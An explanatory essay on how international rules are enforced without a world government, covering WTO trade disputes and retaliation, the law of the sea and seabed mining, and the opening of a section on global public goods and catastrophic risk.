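Twenty-three governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, hoping to prevent a return to the tariff wars of the 1930s. The economists Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate that the main participants then taxed imports at an average of about 22 per cent. Governments lowered these tariffs in eight rounds of bargaining, the last of which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. The WTO administers the GATT along with newer agreements on services and intellectual property.

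In these rounds governments "bind" their tariffs, promising not to charge more than a stated rate on a product. They may charge less, but to go above the bound rate they must renegotiate and offer something in return. The most-favoured-nation rule requires each government to charge all members the same rate. If Brazil lowers its tariff on Japanese cars, Korean cars get the lower rate too. The national treatment rule forbids governments to favour domestic goods, through measures such as taxes or regulations, over imports that have already crossed the border.

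The exceptions are broad. Members of a free trade area, or of a customs union such as the European Union, may charge each other lower tariffs than they charge outsiders. Governments may restrict trade to protect health or conserve natural resources, as long as the restrictions aren't a cover for protectionism. The most open-ended exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in situations such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each government alone decides when this exception applies. But in 2019 a WTO panel hearing a case between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can check whether an emergency exists.

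Under the GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required everyone's consent. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that members used sanctions only once in the GATT's history. Under the WTO, members can block a ruling only if all of them, including the winner, oppose it. The same rule applies to permission to retaliate.

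### A dispute over meat labels

In March 2009 the United States began requiring most food shops to label beef and pork with the animal's countries of origin. American farms and slaughterhouses that bought live cattle and pigs from Canada and Mexico now had to keep those animals apart and document where each had come from. According to the WTO's case summary *US* (2021), the cheapest way to comply was to use only American animals. Canada and Mexico complained that the rule discriminated against their livestock.

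In November 2009 the WTO set up a panel of trade experts for the case. Two years later the panel ruled against the United States, which appealed to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal whose seven members heard appeals in groups of three. In June 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that telling shoppers where their meat comes from is a legitimate aim. But it found that the labels required far more record-keeping from producers than the information reaching shoppers could justify.

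The United States had until May 2013 to comply. It kept the law and issued a new regulation that required more detailed labels and banned mixing meat of different origins. A second panel found that the new rules still disadvantaged imported animals, and the Appellate Body agreed in May 2015.

Canada then asked for the right to impose C$3.068 billion a year in sanctions and Mexico asked for US$713 million, as reported in Reuters' *Canada, Mexico win $1 billion in COOL sanctions* (2015). On 7 December the arbitrators allowed each about a third of its request: C$1.055 billion, then worth US$781 million, for Canada and US$228 million for Mexico. Canada planned to put a 100 per cent surtax on American goods such as mattresses, cherries, maple syrup and ketchup, according to the legal news site JD Supra. These goods have little to do with cattle, but targeting them gave American furniture makers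 and fruit growers a reason to lobby against the labels.

Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork on 18 December, eleven days after the award. The WTO authorised the sanctions three days later, but Canada and Mexico never imposed them. The timing suggests that the threat mattered, though Congress was also under pressure at home. The American industry was divided over the labels, and the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* notes that the House had already voted for repeal in June, and that the Department of Agriculture had expected the rules to cost American businesses about $2.6 billion in the first year.

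Brazil got a different result when it challenged American cotton subsidies. It asked for $2.681 billion in sanctions, and arbitrators allowed $294.7 million, according to a law firm's note by McGivern (2009). The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a new Brazilian cotton institute, and Brazil suspended its retaliation while the two governments discussed limits on the subsidies (Congressional Research Service, *Brazil’s WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*). In effect, the payments let the United States keep breaking the rules for a while without facing retaliation.

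### Why retaliation can hold the rules up

Game theorists analyse this kind of enforcement with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two governments choose whether to keep their tariffs low or raise them. Each earns R if both keep them low and P if both raise them. If one cheats by raising its tariffs while the other keeps them low, the cheater earns T and the other earns less than P. T is greater than R, and R is greater than P, so a government earns more in any single round by raising its tariffs, whatever the other does.

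Repetition changes this. Suppose that each government keeps its tariffs low until the other cheats, and after that keeps them high for ever. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. The round after next then counts for w², and so on. Cooperating for ever is worth:

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

Cheating earns T once and P in every round after that:

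T + wP/(1 − w)

Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, w must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to hold. A government with w = 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by cheating. A government with w = 0.3 gets about 4.3 by cooperating and 5.4 by cheating, so even permanent retaliation would not deter it.

The calculation shows only that cooperation can last without a world police force. Two governments that expect each other to cheat still have no reason to lower their tariffs. The result also assumes that each side sees violations, that the victim can retaliate, and that the relationship continues.

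Trade often meets these conditions. Exporters notice a new tariff at once and complain to their government. Canada bought enough from the United States that taxing those imports could do some damage, and the two countries will always be neighbours.

Downs and colleagues discuss a case from shipping that shows how much compliance depends on whether violations can be seen. From 1954 to 1978, a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but hardly anyone was watching, and they discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has these tanks, and the port can detain a ship that doesn't, which costs the owner about $20,000 a day.

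Delay weakens the threat of retaliation. If a government gains from cheating for k rounds before it starts, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The meat labels were in force for more than six years before the WTO authorised sanctions. With the same payoffs and six yearly rounds, w would have to be at least 0.89 instead of 0.5.

WTO sanctions are also much milder than those in the model. They end when the violator complies, they do not compensate for past losses, and arbitrators normally limit them to the victim's yearly loss. Downs and colleagues point out that a penalty deters cheating only if it costs the violator at least as much as it gains, which may be far more than the victim loses. They suspect that governments deliberately agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when pressure at home is strong, because every government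 expects that a domestic industry will eventually demand protection.

### Whether high compliance proves much

Bruce Wilson, a former head of the WTO's legal division, reviewed the 109 rulings that members had adopted by March 2007. About nine in ten found a violation. In virtually all of those cases the losing government said it would comply, and in most it had already done so.

Records like this one persuaded some scholars that enforcement matters little. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly break treaties because the text is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. On this view, talks and technical help work better than punishment.

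Downs and colleagues objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared the argument to a school board member concluding that rehearsals are useless because orchestras make no more mistakes after rehearsals are cut. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States may likewise comply so often because they mainly sign treaties that require little of them. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

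Their version of the repeated game shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In it, both sides would charge 100 per cent tariffs without a treaty, and w is 0.95. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. The real cuts since 1947 were proportionally much larger, so the relationship between depth and punishment is more useful than the 37 per cent figure, which is a poor guide to actual trade.

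Downs and colleagues named trade law, along with European integration, as one of the best examples of commitments that had deepened over time, and stressed that enforcement had become stronger as well. The earlier GATT had also involved punishment. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took there, often without waiting for permission. Many violations were deliberate. Europe subsidised its oilseed producers and the United States limited sugar imports because domestic producers wanted protection, and few governments claimed to be confused about the rules.

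If the commitments were deep, they should have increased trade. World trade has grown nearly 50-fold in eight decades, according to Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10* (2026), but container ships and growing economies would have increased it anyway. Economists try to separate the effect of the commitments from these other causes with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. In 2004 Andrew Rose used one and found little evidence that members traded more than non-members.

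Later studies mostly disagreed with Rose. Michael Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers pointed out that he had counted as outsiders many colonies and newly independent states to which the GATT's rights and duties applied. After correcting this, they found that the effect was substantial. Mario Larch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that membership had increased trade between members by 171 per cent on average. The estimates differ so widely that the size of the effect remains uncertain. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found that the rules greatly increased the imports of rich countries, which had cut their tariffs, but did little for those of developing countries, which had promised much less. This supports the emphasis on depth, since membership had little effect without substantial commitments.

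### Appeals that nobody can hear

The United States complained for years that the Appellate Body was exceeding its mandate, for example by restricting duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Appointments need every WTO member's consent. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked all new appointments. Two more terms expired in December 2019, which left one judge when three are needed to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

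A government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a tribunal that no longer functions. WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala said that such a case "goes into the void", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Indonesia appealed in this way in 2022, after a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

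In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others created an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between them. The arbitrators have decided a few cases, including one about Colombian duties on European frozen fries. But the arrangement binds only those who join, and the United States has not. Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join.

Governments have kept using the rest of the system. The Jakarta Post counts 55 new disputes as of October 2026. Many disputes end in a settlement, and even a non-binding panel report can help the parties reach one. The loss of appeals matters most when a government has decided not to give way.

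### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country, and higher rates for dozens of them. The tariff ceilings the United States has agreed to at the WTO, called bound rates, average less than 4 per cent. Exceeding those ceilings and charging different countries different rates violates the two most basic rules of the GATT unless an exception applies. The United States invoked national security and denied that the WTO could review its decision. WTO panels had rejected the same defence in December 2022, in cases about Trump's earlier steel and aluminium tariffs, but the Biden administration had appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the cases.

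Other governments' responses depended on how much American pressure they could withstand. China matched the American increases until its tariffs reached 125 per cent and the American ones 145 per cent. Within weeks the two countries agreed on a truce, and each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. The European Union prepared counter-tariffs but suspended them, and in July 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent rate on most of its exports. European governments also relied on American support for Ukraine and for their own defence. Many smaller countries made concessions without retaliating. The model's assumption that the victim can retaliate held for China but much less well for the others.

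American courts obstructed the tariffs more than the WTO did. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of them did not authorise them, and Trump turned to other laws. The importers who brought the case had to rely on American law, which does not let private firms sue over breaches of WTO rules. In the European Union, firms can rely on the bloc's founding treaty in court, as Van Gend en Loos did.

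In a September 2026 law, Congress gave the president a new power to impose tariffs of up to 100 per cent on goods from countries that buy Russian oil or gas and meet certain criteria (TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026)). China and India, the largest potential targets, could face these tariffs because of their foreign policy, regardless of their own tariffs on American goods.

In November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a WTO panel on American tariffs on Brazilian exports (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*). An objection can stop only a first request, so Brazil could still get a panel by asking again, as Russia did in September over the European Union's carbon border charge. But even if Brazil won, the United States could appeal and leave the ruling without effect.

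The members have also failed to repair the system. Their ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 but did not agree on an overall declaration or on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Goh (2026) reports in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* that they did adopt a decision on fisheries subsidies and two others that members had already endorsed in Geneva.

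The hardest dispute was over the members' promise, first made in 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. The United States wanted a long or permanent extension, and Brazil would accept only about two years (Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026)). They did not agree, and the promise lapsed. Another meeting in Geneva in October ended without decisions on the promise or on WTO reform. Because decisions require consensus, Brazil could block the longer extension, just as the United States had been able to disable the Appellate Body.

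### Trade rules without American support

Okonjo-Iweala said in an interview that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods still takes place on most-favoured-nation terms (Addeh 2026, *Okonjo-Iweala*). The WTO's figure before the tariffs of 2025 was about 80 per cent. Most of the rest was also legal, since it took place under free trade agreements and similar arrangements. The eight-point drop is smaller than the American share of world imports, roughly 13 per cent, which suggests that most other governments still charge each other the normal rates.

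The figure probably understates the damage, because goods that a tariff has priced out of the market disappear from the statistics instead of counting as trade on worse terms. The figure also doesn't measure how much firms still trust governments to keep to their tariff rates. Strong growth in trade is not good evidence that the rules are working well. Goods trade grew by 4.6 per cent in 2025, well above the WTO's forecast, but Okonjo-Iweala attributed 42 per cent of that growth to semiconductors and other products for artificial intelligence.

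Still, the rules have survived better than one would expect if they depended entirely on American enforcement. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that international regimes can outlast the dominance of the power that helped create them, because other states still find them useful and would find them hard to rebuild. No member has ever left the WTO, and more than 20 governments are negotiating to join, according to *DDG Nordquist*, a speech by one of its deputy heads. The United States remains a member and has reserved the right to take part in Russia's case against the European Union. Keohane's argument has therefore not faced its hardest test, an outright American departure, and a year and a half of high tariffs is too short a trial to show whether a system nearly eighty years old will last.

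The repeated game helps explain why the rules have survived. Trade consists largely of relationships between pairs of countries. If Japan raises its tariffs on Brazilian goods, Brazil can retaliate whatever the United States does, and both countries know this. American tariffs hurt Japan and Brazil, but the two still gain from trading with each other. Small states have a further reason to keep the rules among themselves, because they need open markets most.

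The protection of weaker countries against the United States has suffered most. Canada and Mexico got the meat labels repealed because a ruling gave them permission to retaliate and the American government accepted the procedure. A country in the same position today could win before a panel and still get nothing. Any sanctions it imposed would lack the WTO's authorisation, and the United States could respond with further tariffs. Downs and colleagues would also expect states to promise each other less in future because enforcement is weaker. The failures in Yaoundé and Geneva are consistent with that, although WTO members struggled to conclude large agreements long before 2019.

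WTO economists estimate that, if the erosion continues, a split into rival blocs would reduce world output by 5.1 per cent by 2050, and a world with only free trade agreements would reduce it by 6.9 per cent. The WTO has an interest in showing that it is needed. Even if its estimates are right, the losses would build up over decades, and governments could reverse some of them by lowering tariffs again. The remaining members can also keep most of the benefits without a leading power, so trade cooperation can withstand the loss of its support relatively well.

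## The law of the sea and its limits

Retaliation plays a smaller part in enforcing the law of the sea than in enforcing trade rules, and the negotiators relied more on courts. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982, has more than 170 parties. In many kinds of dispute, one party can take another before a tribunal without the other's agreement. Membership is a poor guide to which rules a state will keep. The United States follows most of the Convention's rules although it has never joined, and China, which is a party, rejects the best-known ruling against it.

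### From the shore to the deep seabed

The Convention divides the sea by distance from the coast, in nautical miles of 1,852 metres. The first 12 miles are the territorial sea. The coastal state governs it much like its land, except that foreign ships may pass through if they do nothing threatening, a right called "innocent passage". The exclusive economic zone extends to 200 miles. Only the coastal state may fish or drill there, or license others to do so, but foreign ships and aircraft may cross freely. The high seas lie beyond that zone, and no state may claim them.

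Separate rules apply to the seabed. A coastal state has the sole right to the minerals of its continental shelf, which extends past 200 miles in places. The ocean floor beyond every state's shelf makes up around 54 per cent of the world's ocean area, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). The Convention calls it "the Area" and declares it the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any part of it, and all states must share fairly in the profits from mining there.

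The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, manages the Area. Its Assembly includes all parties to the Convention, and its Council of 36 reserves seats for large consumers, investors and exporters of the minerals and for developing countries. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority also has an operational arm, the Enterprise, which is supposed to mine on behalf of all countries.

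Under these rules, a small island alone in the open ocean gives its owner an economic zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles, or about 431,000 square kilometres. A rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own gives its owner only a 12-nautical-mile territorial sea of about 1,550 square kilometres, so the island's zone is nearly 280 times as large.

### One bargain for the whole ocean

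Under the older doctrine, which a United Nations history (1998) traces to the seventeenth century, each coastal state controlled a narrow belt of water and the rest of the sea was free to all. By the mid-twentieth century, coastal states wanted to control more of the sea, partly to keep foreign fleets away from their fish. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to agree on the width of the territorial sea, though the second fell only one vote short.

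A third conference, which lasted from 1973 to 1982, negotiated all the issues as one package. The delegates had concluded that the ocean's problems were too closely related to settle one at a time, according to a United Nations account of the talks (2014). They worked by consensus, and a state that joined the treaty could not exempt itself from parts of it. Every government had to accept some terms it disliked, but could still expect the whole to bring it more advantages than disadvantages.

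The naval powers worried most about straits. Many states had claimed only three miles of territorial sea, which left a strip of high seas down the middle of all but the narrowest straits. With 12 miles on each side, that strip would disappear from more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar. The American and Soviet navies wanted more than innocent passage, which requires submarines to surface and gives aircraft no right to fly over. They obtained a stronger right of "transit passage", under which submarines may stay submerged, aircraft may fly over, and the coastal state may not suspend traffic.

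In return, coastal states received the 200-mile zones, which contained most of the world's fishing grounds. This was a real sacrifice for Japan and the Soviet Union, whose fleets had fished off other countries' coasts. It is also some evidence against the suspicion Downs and colleagues raised about treaties in general, that states promise only what they would have done anyway.

Developing countries got the common heritage rules. President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of them, objecting among other things that companies would have to share their technology. A 1994 agreement removed most of what the industrial countries disliked, and nearly all of them joined. The United States signed that agreement, but joining requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never voted on it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that when the Authority elected new Council members in July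 2026, Italy took a seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

### Following the rules from outside

A rule becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and regard it as a legal duty. It then binds states that never signed a treaty, though a state that has objected consistently from the start may be exempt. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would respect the Convention's balance of interests in traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, when dealing with states that did the same. He also claimed a 200-mile economic zone, one of the largest in the world. In 2023 the American government used the Convention's formula for continental shelves to claim about a million square kilometres of seabed beyond that zone.

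The American position can be explained by self-interest, since the United States gets an exclusive economic zone and passage rights without accepting the seabed rules or the courts. But other states negotiated the Convention as a package, and some object to an outsider claiming only the parts it likes. Iran, which borders the Strait of Hormuz, signed the Convention without ratifying it, and declared when signing that only parties could claim transit passage. American lawyers reply that transit passage is customary law, so non-parties can claim it too. If Iran were right, the American navy would lose a right it values highly, so staying outside the Convention carries some risk for the United States.

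### Compulsory courts and their exceptions

Two parties with a dispute must first try to settle it by talking. If they fail, either can usually start a case. States may choose in advance between the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, and arbitration. If their choices differ, the case goes to arbitration. A government cannot stop a case by refusing to take part. The decision is final and binding, but no police force or common budget backs it.

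The exceptions are large. The Convention gives tribunals no power to decide who owns land, including islands, or to make a coastal state share the fish in its zone. A party may also opt out of cases about sea boundaries, historic title, military activities and some law enforcement. Britain, China, France and Russia, the four permanent members of the UN Security Council that belong to the Convention, have all used this option to some extent.

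A country that opts out of binding rulings can still be brought before a panel. Australia opted out of such rulings on maritime boundaries in March 2002, two months before neighbouring Timor-Leste became independent. Timor-Leste later became the first country to invoke a fallback procedure in which a panel hears both sides and recommends a solution that neither has to accept. The two countries signed a boundary treaty in 2018.

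### A line in the Bay of Bengal

Bangladesh lies in the inward curve of a coast between India and Myanmar. Negotiations over a sea boundary usually start from an equidistance line, where every point is equally far from the two countries' coasts. On a coast that curves inward, the lines from the two sides converge and leave the country in the middle with a narrow wedge of sea. India and Myanmar both favoured equidistance, and decades of talks produced no agreement. In November 2008, Bangladesh and Myanmar sent warships to an area where a South Korean company was exploring for gas under a licence from Myanmar.

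Bangladesh began proceedings against Myanmar and India in October 2009. The Hamburg tribunal drew the boundary with Myanmar in 2012, and five arbitrators drew the one with India in July 2014. The arbitrators started with an equidistance line, then moved it in Bangladesh's favour because it would have cut the country off from too much of the sea. Finally, they compared each country's share of the sea with the length of its coast. India's relevant coast was 1.92 times as long as Bangladesh's and its share of the relevant sea was about 2.8 times as large, but the arbitrators did not consider this seriously disproportionate.

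By its own count, Bangladesh won 19,467 of the 25,602 square kilometres it had disputed with India, or 76 per cent. India accepted the award at once, although its navy was far stronger and no one could have made it comply. Bangladesh redrew its offshore exploration blocks to match.

India had reasons to accept the award beyond respect for the law. It wanted good relations with Bangladesh, and because energy companies avoid contested water, clear title to a quarter of the area could be worth more than a claim to all of it. The award hasn't yet produced the hoped-for gas boom, and Bangladesh's 2024 licensing round attracted no bids. The two countries still disagree about where Bangladesh's coastal baseline runs and about parts of the outer continental shelf, but they argue about these in letters to the United Nations.

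### The South China Sea award

China claims rights within a "nine-dash line" that encloses most of the South China Sea and runs close to the Philippine coast. In 2012 its ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 miles from the Philippine island of Luzon. The Philippines started an arbitration in January 2013.

China had opted out of boundary cases in 2006, and the arbitrators had no power to decide who owned the reefs. The Philippines therefore asked narrower questions, such as whether historic rights could override another state's economic zone and whether any of the reefs counted as a full island. China replied that these questions were really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part. In 2015 the arbitrators rejected this argument for most of the claims, reasoning that they could determine what kind of zone a rock creates without deciding who owns it.

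On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled for the Philippines on nearly everything. They found that any historic rights China had held to resources in other states' zones had ended when the Convention created those zones. They also found that none of the Spratly Islands, a group in the south of the sea, was large or habitable enough to have an economic zone, not even Itu Aba, which has fresh water and a Taiwanese garrison. Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island, therefore lay within the Philippines' zone. The arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved military activities.

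China called the award null and void. It kept the seven artificial islands it had built in the Spratlys, which totalled about 13 square kilometres of new land, and by 2018 American officials were reporting missiles on three of them. Relations at sea improved for a while after Rodrigo Duterte, then the Philippine president, set the award aside to seek Chinese investment. In late 2016 China let Filipino boats fish around Scarborough Shoal again.

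From 2023, Chinese coast guard ships repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine boats. In June 2024, a Filipino sailor lost a thumb when Chinese crews armed with knives and axes confronted a supply mission to Second Thomas Shoal. The two governments reached an understanding about supplies the following month. In August 2025, a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship that was chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal, and a month later China declared a nature reserve there.

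India and China were both much stronger than the neighbours that sued them, so power alone cannot explain why India complied and China didn't. India lost some water it was not using and gained a settled border. China would have had to give up bases, fishing grounds and control over a sea that it considers vital to its security. An agreed boundary was of little use to it on those terms. Merchant ships kept crossing the South China Sea throughout the dispute. China's own trade depends on that traffic, so it has a strong reason to respect the right of passage.

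### What a defied ruling can change

On the eve of the award, the political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would ignore it, as great powers do. He wrote that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted a ruling on the law of the sea that it believed infringed its sovereignty or security.

Defenders of the courts reply that a ruling can matter even when the loser rejects it. Other governments have changed their claims and arguments since the 2016 award. Indonesia cited it in a letter to the United Nations in 2020, and the United States endorsed its main findings that July. Britain, France and Germany sent a joint note in September rejecting China's claim to historic rights. In 2024 the Philippines wrote the award into national law. Without the award, each of China's neighbours would have to build its own case against the nine-dash line.

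Russia's treatment of the *Arctic Sunrise* is better evidence of how states behave. In 2013 Russia seized this Greenpeace ship and the 30 people aboard after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. The Netherlands, where the ship was registered, took the case to the Hamburg tribunal, which ordered Russia to release the ship and crew on payment of a bond. Russia denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction and refused to take part, but it freed the crew within weeks under an amnesty and released the ship in 2014. In 2019 it agreed to pay the Netherlands €2.7 million, half of what arbitrators had awarded. The tribunal's order may not have been the main reason for the amnesty, which passed as the Winter Olympics in Sochi approached, but the 2019 payment is harder to explain without the arbitrators' ruling.

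But Russia gave up very little that it wanted. In the South China Sea, the award has had little effect on China's conduct. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research programme in Washington, judged in 2019 that China was complying with just two of the 11 parts of the award it examined. Even the change in claims may be reversible. In November 2024 Indonesia signed a statement with China about joint development in areas of "overlapping claims", a phrase it had long avoided, though its foreign ministry then denied having recognised the Chinese claim. The award did strengthen the Philippines' legal and diplomatic position, as the defenders say, but it has not kept Chinese ships out of the Philippine zone.

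### The high seas agreement

States are still adding to the Convention. In June 2023, after nearly two decades of talks, they adopted an agreement, often called the High Seas Treaty, to protect marine life outside national waters. It entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026). By late October it had 104, as allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) reports. China, Japan and Brazil are among them. The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it.

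Parties to the High Seas Treaty can create protected areas on the high seas and take emergency measures when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm to marine life. They must also assess the environmental effects of planned activities. If they can't agree on a protected area by consensus, three quarters of those voting can create one. This goes further than ASEAN's consensus rule, but a party that objects on certain grounds can opt out of the decision. The state in charge of an activity decides for itself whether to go ahead after an assessment, and warships are exempt. Regional fisheries bodies keep their power to set quotas, as Climate Adaptation Platform's *High Seas Treaty Unlocks Global Ocean Conservation Progress* notes, so the treaty leaves fishing, one of the main pressures on marine life, largely to them.

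The parties have not yet taken any decisions. Their first conference meets in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027 and has to set up a secretariat, a scientific body and the funding arrangements. Belgium, Chile and China have all offered to host the secretariat. If consensus fails, a secret ballot will decide by a two-thirds majority. Rapid ratification shows that many governments want to be involved in ocean rules, but it will be harder for them to close waters where a powerful member has fishing fleets.

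### Who may mine the common heritage

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The International Seabed Authority has issued contracts to explore for them but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. Some members want those rules soon, but as of July 2026, 46 others want a moratorium or a pause because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed.

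In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up licences under a 1980 American law that Congress had meant as a stopgap while states negotiated the Convention. In January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single application. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres. This area partly overlaps with those where its sister companies hold contracts from the Authority, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). American applications also cover some 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise, as delegates complained in July.

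The United States relies on the older freedom of the high seas, under which anyone may take minerals from a seabed that belongs to nobody. It argues that the common heritage rules bind only states that accepted them. It objected to those rules from the beginning, which helps its claim to be exempt even if they have become customary law. Its opponents answer that more than 170 parties have agreed that nobody may mine the Area without the Authority's approval, and that common ownership means little if one state can take the minerals on its own. *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes much the same complaint. China thus defends the seabed rules while rejecting the 2016 award, and the United States does the reverse.

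The Authority's members defended its exclusive mandate at their July 2026 session but did little about the challenge to it. They could not agree to ask the Hamburg tribunal's seabed chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. They also extended the exploration contract of a Metals Company subsidiary sponsored by Naoero (Nauru), a decision that Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) called a reward for the company. Several governments said the extension would not prejudice an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. Two of the company's subsidiaries have challenged that inquiry before the chamber.

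No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. In November 2026, the American government auctioned mining leases for seabed off American Samoa. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reports that this seabed is under American jurisdiction, so the leases are separate from the dispute over the Area. NOAA planned to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application for the Pacific site. Certification would only move the project into environmental review, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Conservation groups are already suing over an earlier certification for exploration alone. Even so, a senior NOAA official has promised the first commercial permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

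Even with an American permit, the company would need somewhere to process the nodules, and it has been looking for plants abroad as well as in the United States. The Convention forbids its parties to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the Authority's system, so a government such as Japan's could refuse to let its smelters handle the nodules. A refusal would raise the company's costs but would not stop it from mining. A government that depends on American protection or wants a supply of metals that China does not control may prefer to let the cargo in.

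## What catastrophic technological risk requires of states

Preventing the escape of an engineered virus requires a different kind of coordination from regulating tariffs or seabed mining. When one government raises its tariffs or licenses a seabed mine on its own, the others may lose money, but most can go on trading and sailing under the old rules. An engineered virus that escaped from one country's laboratory could kill people everywhere, however careful the other governments had been.

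### Five kinds of coordination problem

Economists call safety from a worldwide danger a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. Each country therefore has a reason to let the others provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount everyone receives can equal the sum of all contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). If three states contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, each of them gets 16 units when the sum counts, 2 when the weakest link counts and 9 when the best shot counts. Raising the middle contribution from 5 to 6 increases the amount each state gets only when the sum counts.

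The economist Scott Barrett organised his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around these three cases and two more, mutual restraint and shared conventions. He had worked out much of the scheme in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. One country with the right rockets can do it for everybody, and if the benefit to that country alone exceeds the cost, it has a reason to act without a treaty. The asteroid may still go undeflected if several countries have the rockets and each waits for another to pay.

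Reducing greenhouse gas emissions depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it tends to cut too little. Polluting industries may also move to countries that have made no cuts.

Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it, because it can return from the last country where it survives. According to the estimates Barrett used, spending about $100 million once on eradicating smallpox brought the world benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. The programme still nearly failed, and governments gave very little beyond what the World Health Organization's rules required.

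Arms limits require mutual restraint and present the same prisoner's dilemma as tariffs. Navigation rules are conventions, so once most ships and aircraft follow one, nobody gains by departing from it. Sweden voluntarily switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already did.

People cooperate better than one might expect in weakest-link problems, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in these problems and the most when only the largest contribution counted. In a weakest-link problem, a player who gives less than the others reduces his own reward along with theirs. The difficulty comes from participants who cannot do their part, like some of the poor countries where smallpox persisted, or who do not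 want the shared benefit.

### Where the fields belong

Most fields involve several of these problems at once. The table gives an example of each where a clear one exists.

| Field | Best effort | Sum of efforts | Weakest link | Mutual restraint | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | – | – | – | keeping tariffs low | common customs codes |
| The sea | – | limiting catches on the high seas | – | not enclosing others' waters | navigation rules |
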